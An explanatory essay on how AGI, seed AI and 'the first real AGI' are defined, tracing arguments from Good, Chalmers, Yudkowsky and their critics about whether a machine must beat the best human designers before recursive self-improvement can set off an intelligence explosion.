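# Seed AGI, "the First Real AGI" and the Case for a Human-Competitive Definition of AGI

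## Terms for a machine that could start an intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad cognitive ability comparable to a human's, unlike narrow AI, which does one kind of thing, such as playing chess. Several large companies say AGI is their goal, but people who use the term may mean very different machines. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, says in *AGI*, its overview of definitions, that ChatGPT and Gemini count as "Emerging AGI" on a scale Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. METR itself uses the term only for AI that does almost all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last months. ChatGPT is already on sale, whereas a machine that met METR's definition could take over most of the desk work in the economy.

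The two speakers disagree partly because they compare the machine with different humans, who may be an ordinary adult, a trained expert or the best scientist alive. Some writers instead mean a machine that could set off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, and they care about its likeness to a human only insofar as it affects the machine's ability to do this.

The intelligence explosion is supposed to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, to cover research in which humans still do almost all the work as well as research in which AI does most of it. Anthropic says that its developers already use AI to write more than 80 percent of the code for its AI systems. That counts as recursive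 self-improvement in Ord's sense, but a researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that it was not yet the genuine kind. People still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and they still have to check its work line by line.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic description of the idea in 1965. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, note that self-improvement loops often level off because each round yields less than the last. Even without human involvement, training runs and experiments would still take time, computing power and money. If the gains are large enough to overcome these constraints, growth could become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself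 rises with capability. A hyperbolic curve mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date, but in practice some limit would bend it into an S-shape first, and nobody knows how high that limit is.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* treats it as the product of an intelligence explosion, and AGI as a system about as capable as a human across many domains. Takeoff is the transition from a stated starting level of AI, often "human level", to superintelligence, so its length depends on the starting level chosen.

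### Names by function and names by level

The term "seed AI" defines a system by what it can start. In its glossary, AISafety.info, a group that writes introductions to the field, requires only that a seed AI be good enough at programming AI to set off recursive self-improvement that could continue all the way to superintelligence. The group adds that such a system might not have to qualify as AGI at the outset. It defines "human-level AI" by level of ability, as AI that can solve most of the cognitive problems an average human can.

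Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer, coined another functional term, PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He argued that AI able to automate human research and development would have explosive effects whether or not it was an AGI. "Transformative AI" is defined solely by its impact, which must be at least as big as that of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution.

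Function and level don't always go together. A machine might be hopeless at law or small talk and still be an excellent designer of AI systems. An average adult cannot design a better neural network, so it isn't obvious how a machine that only matched an average adult would start an intelligence explosion. One possible answer is that software doesn't tire, and its owners can run it faster and copy it at will, with everything it has learned. A million copies of a mediocre researcher may accomplish a great deal, or they may just produce more mediocre research. How far speed and numbers can substitute for talent is an open question, and much of the disagreement about what an "average" AGI could set off depends on this.

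Names for a level and names for a function also differ in how one could check them. To test a level, an examiner can give people and machines the same tasks and compare the results. A function is harder to test, because whether a system can start an intelligence explosion also depends on how many chips are available for experiments and how hard the remaining improvements are to find. The same model could be a seed AI if computing power were plentiful but not if it were scarce. Researchers can at least look for the process on a small scale. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) asks whether there is a public, reproducible experiment in which one AI system improves another's code, keeps the changes that perform better and repeats this over several generations. It acknowledges in its introduction that such an experiment would not prove full AGI. This is right, because researchers can gather evidence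 of self-improvement without settling what level a system has reached.

### Which human?

Anyone who names a machine by its level of ability also has to specify whose level they mean. The writer Jasmine Sun complains in *agi (disambiguation)* that news reports briefly define AGI as AI that is better than humans at cognitive tasks, without making clear whether this means some humans or all. Four answers come up repeatedly.

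| Human reference point | What the machine must do | Where the standard appears |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Match an ordinary person on most cognitive tasks | "Human-level AI" in AISafety.info; AGI in Genewein and colleagues |
| Skilled professional | Do the work of people trained for it | AGI in METR |
| Best person in each field | Surpass the leading mathematician at mathematics, the leading engineer at engineering, and so on | Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965 |
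| Large group of experts | Outperform something like a whole research field | Superintelligence in Genewein and colleagues |

The top and bottom rows are very far apart. For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts' time and technology because people can do more with better tools, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one.

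The same machine can also have different names in different rows. Genewein and colleagues allow that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their full standard for superintelligence. METR would call much the same system AGI. The meaning of "median" also depends on the population. Genewein and colleagues speak of the median human and equate this with the "Competent" grade on the 2023 DeepMind scale, but that grade refers to the median *skilled* adult. The difference may be small for everyday reasoning, but it is large for drafting a contract, which most adults cannot do and the median lawyer does every week.

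A level of AI capability depends on the range of tasks a system can do as well as how well it does them. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines AGI almost entirely by range, as skill at intellectual tasks at least as varied as those a human can do, and treats "human-level AI" as the more ambiguous term.

### Why one system can pass and fail at once

People's abilities tend to go together. Somebody who is good at algebra is usually a decent reader too, which is why psychologists can speak of a general factor of intelligence and why "the level of an average adult" means something definite. AI systems' abilities are more uneven. Sun points out that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letter r in "strawberry". Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems in 2026 constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow (a finite-time blowup for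 the forced Navier–Stokes problem) and moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The researchers describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. They expect the first AGI, by their median-human standard, to be superhuman on many tasks when it arrives.

The share of tasks a definition covers can matter as much as which human it uses for comparison. Suppose a machine beats the best human at seventy out of a hundred tasks but does worse than an average adult at the other thirty. It would meet a standard that requires beating the best human at "most tasks", but fail one that requires matching an average adult at "all tasks". The rows of the table are therefore in order of difficulty only if every definition requires the same share of tasks, and they don't. AISafety.info and Genewein and colleagues require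 "most" tasks when they define human level, while METR requires the "vast majority" of non-physical work.

A system's ability can also vary with the length of the task. It could match an expert for an hour but fail to work coherently over a month. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed grading systems by how long a task takes a person. A "1-second AGI" can do most of what a human does in a second, such as recognising an object in a picture, and a "1-month AGI" can develop a new app.

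Whether a machine could start an intelligence explosion depends on which thirty tasks it fails. AI research can go on if the machine can't negotiate a salary, but if it can't judge whether an experimental result is any good, the research loop stops at every turn until a person does so. Yang raised this kind of objection in Der Spiegel.

### Where the term "AGI" came from

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that later writers cite is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take a human's place in essentially any industrial or military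 operation. His examples include managing a mine and planning a battle. The standard is whether a system can replace a human, and it does not require consciousness or anything else that the job does not need.

Gubrud also predicted an intelligence explosion in 1997, but he kept it out of his definition, which was based on a level of ability. Once AI systems reached human-equivalent knowledge and reasoning, he wrote, they would probably be able to work as engineers on their own improvement, outperform people at it and produce an "explosion of intelligence". The writer Vernor Vinge's "technological singularity" rested on the same reasoning. Gubrud added that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability at once, because it could work without breaks, draw directly on databases and be copied without a twenty-year education.

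The term later arose again independently. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he asked friends for a less controversial title and that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In an interview with MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he said that "Real AI" had been too edgy a title, since narrow AI is real AI in its own way. He also found fault with the new name because, in his view, no actual intelligence is ever totally general.

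In a 2011 draft of their chapter *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, published in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called AGI "the emerging term of art used to denote 'real' AI". They described a consensus that existing AI lacked generality. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, could not play checkers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can learn to do both by watching them. These examples don't specify how *well* an AGI must do such things, so a machine that built mediocre dams and hives would seem to qualify.

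### "Seed AI", "seed AGI" and "first real AGI"

"Seed AI" is the established term. The entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, credits the term to Yudkowsky and describes a program that rewrites its own source code without human help, perhaps starting from very low intelligence. The entry calls the program an AGI from the beginning, but AISafety.info does not require it to start as one. Scholars also use the term. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put it in the title of *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), and *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* used it in 2026.

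"Seed AGI" is a rarer variant, and its clearest appearance in a title has little to do with explosions. *Bounded seed-AGI* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014) describes a control system named AERA that starts from a small amount of code written by its designers, builds models of its experience and reprograms itself as it runs. A prototype learned to take part in live spoken and visual dialogue by observing people. The "seed" is the starting code, which a related technical report, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), describes as a minimal set of instructions general enough to get the system going in any of its target environments. "Bounded" means that AERA improves itself only within limits that its designers set. In discussions of takeoff, a seed AGI is instead any system able to initiate an intelligence explosion, whatever the size of its code. Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment,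 uses the plainer label "RSI-capable AGI" for nearly the same thing in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. By 2026 the abbreviation was common enough for the education company DeepLearning.AI to run an article headlined *RSI Is the New AGI*.

"First real AGI" is an informal phrase with no standard definition. As in Goertzel's working title, "real" excludes systems that the speaker thinks have a weaker claim to the name. In 2002 those were chess programs and similar software. Now they include chatbots that a published scale already classes as a kind of AGI. Some speakers mean the first machine that can compete with the best human minds, and others mean the first that could start an intelligence explosion. Many assume that these will be the same machine.

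## Good and Chalmers: why the best human is the reference point

The assumption that a machine must outdo the best human minds before it can start an intelligence explosion goes back to 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

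Good's argument depends on the words "however clever." Engineers can't build a machine better than the best one they can design. If their machine is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than itself. As long as a better machine is also a better designer, its successor can repeat the step. But if the machine designs only as well as an average adult, its best design is probably worse than the engineers' best and may well be worse than the machine itself, so the first step of Good's argument doesn't follow. The machine has to design better than the people who designed it, and the cleverest people matter because they are likely to be the designers.

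Good's definition requires more than this argument uses. A machine that was slightly better than its makers at designing machines, but incompetent at law, would satisfy every step. The definition may also require too little in another respect, because no single person designs a modern computer. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that new machines come out of a large system of tools and people, of which human ingenuity is only one component. Designers already rely on programs for calculations that no human could make, and growth has so far continued without an abrupt explosion. Vinding borrows the writer Ramez Naam's example of the chip maker Intel, which uses giant teams and its own products to design the next generation of chips. A machine could be better than each of Intel's engineers and still not be better than the whole company at designing chips.

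Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture at IBM, set no particular level and asked only for a machine "good enough" to design a better one. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it approached some "critical size", so there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had a genius in mind. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For a small percentage more, they could build "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

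Good took little interest in average machines because he expected brilliant ones to cost hardly any more. When the physicist B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, Good agreed that one of "ordinary intellectual attainments" would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. This was a guess about cost, and the similarity of human brains does little to support it. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* accepts that the brains of the least and most able people have much the same design, but denies that this makes a genius about as easy to design as someone far less able. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation between people, a weaker brain is a good design with faults in it. Engineers starting from nothing might arrive at a weak design long before a good one.

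### Chalmers's three levels

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument with explicit premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion can see what they have to deny. He distinguished three levels of machine and called the lowest simply "AI". This is confusing because most people would call a chess program AI, and it doesn't reach that level.

| Level | Definition | Who designs it |
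|---|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human | People |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human | People, perhaps with help from AI |
| AI++ | At least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse | AI+ systems, each creating the next |

The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
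3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He adds "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead.

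Chalmers supports the third premise with Good's argument, which he turns into a mathematical induction. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, who may be human, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. After that, each system AIₙ creates a system AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ. If this can continue long enough, the steps add up to the distance between the best human and superintelligence. On some scales, many equal steps might still not amount to much, so Chalmers treats δ as a ratio. If every system is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, for example, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

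Chalmers's induction relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says it might fail if a 10 percent gain in intelligence led to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 percent above its starting point, however many generations followed. But a total can also grow without limit while the gains shrink, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which Yampolskiy (2017) cites in *The Singularity May Be Near*. The two series aren't evidence about AI, but they show that whether growth levels off depends on how quickly the gains shrink.

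In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers discusses a parody that he thinks worth taking seriously, which challenges the same thesis and came from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose that people train a "superteacher" who teaches better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This explosion is hard to believe in, because a teacher can be 10 percent better than a colleague without having pupils who go on to teach 10 percent better, and the pupils' brains have limits that no lesson removes. AI designers have the advantage that they can change the learner as well as the lessons, but that is a fact about AI, which the form of Good's argument doesn't establish.

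Chalmers also offers a version that doesn't rely on a general notion of intelligence. It requires some capacity, G, that people can give to a machine in a greater amount than they have themselves. Having more G must also make a person or machine proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. Programming ability might be an example. If another capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, correlates with G, it will rise too. This version applies better to machines with uneven abilities. It also changes who the "best human" is, because the machine has to surpass the people who are best at creating systems with G rather than the most intelligent person alive.

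### What fails if the machine is only average

Suppose researchers' best machine has only average human ability, which makes it AI in Chalmers's sense but not AI+. The induction then has no first step, because AI₁ has to exceed its creator and this machine falls short of the researchers who created it. If design ability is proportional to intelligence, the machine will design worse systems than they could, and a series of such machines might well get worse with each generation.

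The second premise fills this gap without requiring the average machine to do any research. Chalmers calls a method of producing AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since, as he remarks, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation, simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning, artificial evolution and ordinary programming look more promising. People who have trained a system to average ability can presumably reach AI+ by improving the learning algorithm or extending the training.

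The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough, since it only has to take the system from human level to somewhere beyond the best human. After that, AI+ systems would find new methods of their own.

On this account, the researchers who built the average machine go on to build the better one, and they could do so without the average machine's help. An average machine could therefore come shortly before an explosion without helping to cause it. Anyone who wants the name "AGI" to mark the start of the explosion then has a reason to reserve it for machines that can compete with the best human minds. For someone who wants early warning, the average machine is the more useful milestone, as long as the second premise is true.

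The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that it is. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he accuses Chalmers of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Learning algorithms often reach a ceiling on a task that no amount of tuning gets them past. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but a program that recognised speech better was no better at improving deep learning, which people had to do through hard work.

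Walsh is right about speech recognition, but this isn't much of an objection to the second premise, in which people extend the method. He reports that the recent advances came largely from larger data sets and deeper networks, which sounds like an extendible method. AI has also since begun to improve the methods that produce it. Ord's examples in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* include AI systems that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computing time in such networks.

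### Why should human level be special?

Walsh also objects to using human intelligence as the reference point. Intelligence runs along a spectrum from the cockroach through the mouse to the human, and people vary in intelligence too. Writers who treat human intelligence as a tipping point rarely make clear whether a machine has to pass the average person or the smartest human ever. Walsh adds that Copernicus and Darwin should have taught people to be suspicious when humans seem special. He accepts that there may be a tipping point at some level of intelligence, but sees no reason to expect it at the human level.

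Some of the published replies try to show that human level is special. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly the same functions as a universal computer. This threshold is real, but a cheap laptop with unlimited memory would be past it, and so would the least talented adult with enough time and paper. It therefore can't separate systems that could start an intelligence explosion from systems that couldn't.

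Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, rely instead on the physicist Max Tegmark. Evolution produces both the "hardware" and the "software" of bacteria. People can redesign their own software by going to school, and an AGI would be the first form of life with designed hardware as well. This is a good reason to expect quick progress once there is a competent designer. But a human-level machine might not be one, since an average human isn't.

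A better reply is that the species doesn't matter. In Good's argument, the threshold is the ability of whoever designs the machines. If chimpanzees built computers, a machine would have to outdo the best chimpanzee engineers. Human level is relevant because humans build the machines, and the threshold is therefore the level of the leading AI designers. Walsh asked whether the machine must surpass the average person or the smartest person ever. Neither is the right threshold, since even the smartest person ever may have had no talent for designing learning algorithms.

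Walsh responds to a related argument, that humans are special because only they are intelligent enough to design new intelligence. He objects that this assumes its conclusion, that people are clever enough to build a machine that can start a runaway process. The objection is fair against anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is inevitable. It doesn't work against the argument about designers, which is conditional. People may never build a machine that is a better designer than they are, but if they do, that machine can design one better than itself.

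But Walsh also warns that even a superhuman AI might be unable to set off an explosion, and the reply about designers doesn't answer this. A machine that has surpassed its designers can make at least one further improvement, but that improvement could be small, slow or the last. Yampolskiy raises a related worry about self-understanding. Human programmers have access to their own source code, DNA, but still can't explain how it produces their intelligence. No one knows how far above human ability a system would have to be to understand itself. The comparison is a little unfair to machines, because engineers have records of how they trained a system, while humans have no such record of their evolution. Still, a machine would seem to need at least the ability of the best designers to carry on without them, and it may need much more.

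The process might need less in two ways. Chalmers notes that it could in principle begin with a system that is far below human level overall but has a special capacity to improve itself, which is the idea behind Yudkowsky's "seed AI". Weaker machines might also make up for their weakness by being numerous or fast.

### Numbers and speed in place of brilliance

Suppose a leading AI research team of thirty people gets a machine exactly as able as a median programmer. One copy running at human speed would be about as useful as a junior colleague. It could fix bugs and set up experiments, but the human researchers would have better ideas about what to try, and if they all resigned, progress would nearly stop. Now suppose the team has ten thousand copies, each running fifty times as fast as a person.

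If the team stays, the gain depends on how much of its work the copies can take over. Suppose the researchers spend half their time coding and the rest choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Even if the copies did all the coding instantly, the team would work only twice as fast, because people would still do everything else at their old pace. If coding took up nine-tenths of their time, the team would work ten times as fast.

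If the team resigns, the copies have to come up with the ideas too. Perhaps one in a thousand of a median programmer's ideas for improving an AI system is any good. Ten thousand copies with one idea each would then have ten good ones, which might be as many as the thirty researchers have in a year, but the copies would still have to find them. Many copies can replace a few brilliant researchers when bad ideas are easy to detect. If a test takes a minute on a single chip, the copies can try everything. If it takes a training run that costs a million dollars, trying everything costs ten billion, and the copies need the researchers' judgement about which ideas to test, which they lack.

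Good was optimistic about what many machines could achieve together. In 1962 Good pointed out that machines could communicate so closely that they acted as a single machine, whereas human committees have to rely on "the slow medium of speech". Economists who model research are less optimistic about adding researchers. As Ord explains, their equations usually allow for a "stepping-on-toes effect", in which twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If progress rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, ten thousand copies would achieve as much as a hundred independent researchers of the same ability. Copies of one program may duplicate more work than people do, since they are likely to think of the same things.

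Some recent models treat the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, so more efficient software amounts to a larger workforce. Ord points out that these models describe a "labour explosion", in which systems do more and more work without necessarily getting cleverer. Because the models start with AI that can already do research as well as a human, they can't be used to show that a crowd of median programmers would be enough.

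The size of the crowd depends on what each member costs to run. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, part of an online guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that "human-level" can mean matching a human at any cost or matching one for what a human costs. If running one median programmer takes a whole data centre, nobody will have ten thousand of them. Another part of the guide, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence that comes from speed, from numbers and from quality. Large groups do best at tasks that can be split up and done in parallel, while a mind of higher quality can do things that people can't do in practice. Bostrom adds that each kind could eventually lead to the others. A large enough crowd might therefore build a mind of higher quality, although this assumes that a crowd can design one.

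Speed raises much the same problem. Walsh, adapting an idea of Vinge's, says that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decently, but admits that this is speculation until it can be tested on a simulated dog. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a human, which would give it more than a millennium of mental work in a day. A median programmer is a much better candidate for acceleration than a dog. Walsh says that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training. A program running a thousand times as fast as a human could complete a ten-year education in under four days if the education consisted of reading and thinking, but it would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

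Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, but he thinks that speed and numbers together could come close to producing superintelligence even if no cleverer algorithms exist. He asks us to imagine a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. As he notes, the project employed hundreds of geniuses, so the example shows what speed can do for existing talent.

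Chalmers's best evidence on the other side is Alan Turing. He writes that relatively small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, as when Turing designs a computer and an average human designs "nothing of importance". If so, a million average designers may not be able to replace one Turing. The comparison is a little unfair because the average human had never studied mathematics. The median mathematician of Turing's day would be a better test. A fast machine might make up whatever part of the gap between that mathematician and Turing came from study and practice. If no amount of study would have closed some of the gap, extra speed wouldn't close that part either, and extra copies would help only if some of them happened to have the idea and somebody could recognise it.

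## Yudkowsky's seed AI and Bostrom's crossover

Good's argument requires a machine that already designs better than its makers, but Yudkowsky planned to start with a much less capable one. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposed building a "seed AI" that would be "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time, until it surpassed people. Yudkowsky wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would otherwise come first. He had already used the term in 1998, when *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, a mailing-list message announcing a half-finished essay, listed a chapter on seed AIs.

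By 2001 Yudkowsky had expanded the theory into a long web document, "General Intelligence and Seed AI". His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin were then calling "Real AI", defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Self-understanding and recursive self-improvement require more than self-modification, which just means that the program changes its own code, as computer viruses also do.

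A program's self-understanding comes in degrees. At the lowest level, it can rewrite code without changing the method the code uses, like an optimising compiler, which turns a programmer's text into fast machine instructions. At the next level, it can identify what a piece of code is for, so it can recognise that two differently built lists do the same job. At a higher level, it can connect a method to some measure of the method's usefulness, and so invent and test new methods. At the highest level, it has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system and can add a new mental process that contributes to that intelligence. Yudkowsky warns that even a program at this level might invent nothing better than its programmers could.

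Self-improvement is recursive only if it makes the system better at improving itself. A program that speeds up its own image recognition has improved itself, but it is no better at finding the next improvement.

LessWrong contrasts seed AI with projects that try to build a mind equal to a person's in one go, such as Cyc, a long effort to put common-sense knowledge into a computer, and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. People improve those systems by editing them, whereas the designers of a seed AI expect it to take over the editing. They can therefore start it with very little intelligence, as long as its parts already work together. Yudkowsky was willing to begin with a "complete but imbecilic mind".

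### How a weak program could improve itself

Yudkowsky pointed out that a program can improve on the work of people who think better than it does, as optimising compilers already did. Compilers are fast and never get bored, so they can do far more work polishing machine instructions than any human would, although a patient programmer might still beat them on a short stretch of critical code. He expected an AI to have similar advantages in more interesting parts of programming. People have no sense for code comparable to sight, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who puts down one pixel at a time. If programmers gave an AI such a sense, which he called a "codic modality", it might beat people at programming well before it matched them overall.

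Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, divided the development of a seed AI into three stages. In the first, the AI modifies itself unintelligently while its programmers try to give it general intelligence. In the second, it uses what general intelligence it has to understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. In the third, its skills, above all its design skills, rise to human level, or it gets more computing power. A "hard takeoff" begins when the AI no longer needs significant human help to keep improving and won't stop until it is well past human intelligence. He thought this would probably happen after the AI had a humanlike *kind* of intelligence but "significantly before" it had a human *amount*. He said he did not know which of the abilities he planned to build were necessary. He thought he could list enough to cause a hard takeoff, but that one might start without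 some of them.

Yudkowsky had drawn out a practical consequence of that uncertainty a few weeks earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), where he compared planning for AI to planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will cross the bridge, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many. Similarly, a cautious forecaster assumes that an AI must be nearly equal to humans before its self-improvement takes off, while anyone trying to make the AI safe should assume that self-modifying systems *without* general intelligence could begin the process. The sensible threshold therefore depends on its purpose, and a definition that suits a forecast could be dangerous in a safety plan.

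Yudkowsky thought the differences between people were superficial compared with the machinery they all share, and said that AI researchers should try to reproduce that machinery. He was not much interested in which human a machine had to match. He also doubted that a human-equivalent AI would exist for long, because an AI would have a different mixture of strengths from a person's and there was no reason for its progress to stop at the level evolution happened to have reached. This puts him at odds with Chalmers, whose induction could begin only after a machine had surpassed the most intelligent human. For Yudkowsky, the important boundary was the point at which improvement could continue without people, and in 2002 he wrote that nobody had any idea where it was.

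### Weak and strong self-improvement

To explain what was new about a seed AI, Yudkowsky divided any process that improves with experience into an *improver*, which does the work, and a *content base*, which it works on. In human culture, the improver is the brain and the content is knowledge. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, so culture has grown faster and faster, but the brain has stayed roughly the same for about fifty thousand years. Evolution likewise produced increasingly intelligent primates without itself improving. Yudkowsky calls these processes weakly self-improving. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, because the improver would be part of what it improves.

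Yudkowsky concluded that a seed AI's early progress could easily be slower than the growth of human culture, since it would start with hardly any intelligence, and that its programmers would do nearly all the useful work for a long time. His critics sometimes overlook this. He expected recursive self-improvement to follow once a seed AI existed, and warned against treating self-improvement as a shortcut to building one.

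Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of self-improving software ranks programs similarly. Programs in the lowest group modify themselves without improving, as when a virus disguises its code. Those in the middle group make limited improvements by tuning their own settings, but they keep the same basic method and soon run into diminishing returns. Recursively self-improving software would get "better at getting better" and could replace its method with a completely different one several times. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

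He illustrates how self-application can fail to be recursive in this sense with a supercompiler, a program that makes other programs faster. If somebody runs it on its own code, it might become 20 percent faster, and running the faster version on itself might bring another 3 percent. After a few more rounds there is nothing left to gain. The supercompiler now finds the same improvements more quickly, but it can't find new ones. Buying more memory doesn't count either, according to Yampolskiy, though inventing a faster type of memory would.

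Improvement is also harder to define for a general system than for a compiler. A change that makes an AI better at mathematics may make it worse at conversation, so someone has to decide whether the new version is better overall. Yampolskiy suggests measuring general intelligence with IQ tests adapted for machines. This assumes that a machine's abilities rise and fall together, but they do so much less than a person's. For a seed AI, the relevant measure would be its skill at producing the next version, and it could improve at that while getting worse at almost everything else.

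He also allows for a mixed system, in which people and an AI improve the AI together. He classes this as indirect self-improvement, since the people stay the same while their tools get better. Most AI development now looks like this, and it is hard to say when it becomes direct self-improvement.

### Returns on reinvestment

Whether a self-improving system takes off or stalls depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and introduced it with *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron.

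The same arithmetic can be done for improvements to an AI. Suppose that programmers make one unit of improvement, and that every unit enables the system to find *k* further units by itself. The first unit leads to *k* more, these lead to *k* × *k* more, and so on:

total = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is less than 1, the total has a limit. Everything after the first unit is the same series again, multiplied by *k*, so total = 1 + *k* × total, and therefore total = 1/(1 − *k*).

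| *k* | Total improvement from one initial unit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At *k* = 0.5, self-improvement doubles what the programmers achieved. At 0.9 it multiplies it by ten, which could look like the start of an explosion before it stops. Yampolskiy's supercompiler, with a gain of 20 percent followed by one of 3 percent, has a *k* of about 0.15. Near 1, the total is very sensitive to small changes in *k*, so a forecaster who estimates *k* at 0.9 when it is really 0.99 will be wrong by a factor of ten. If *k* is really 1.01, the error has no limit.

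Yudkowsky's physical example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time, until Fermi ordered one more pull and predicted that the count would not level off again. The count then doubled every two minutes, with *k* at 1.0006, until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

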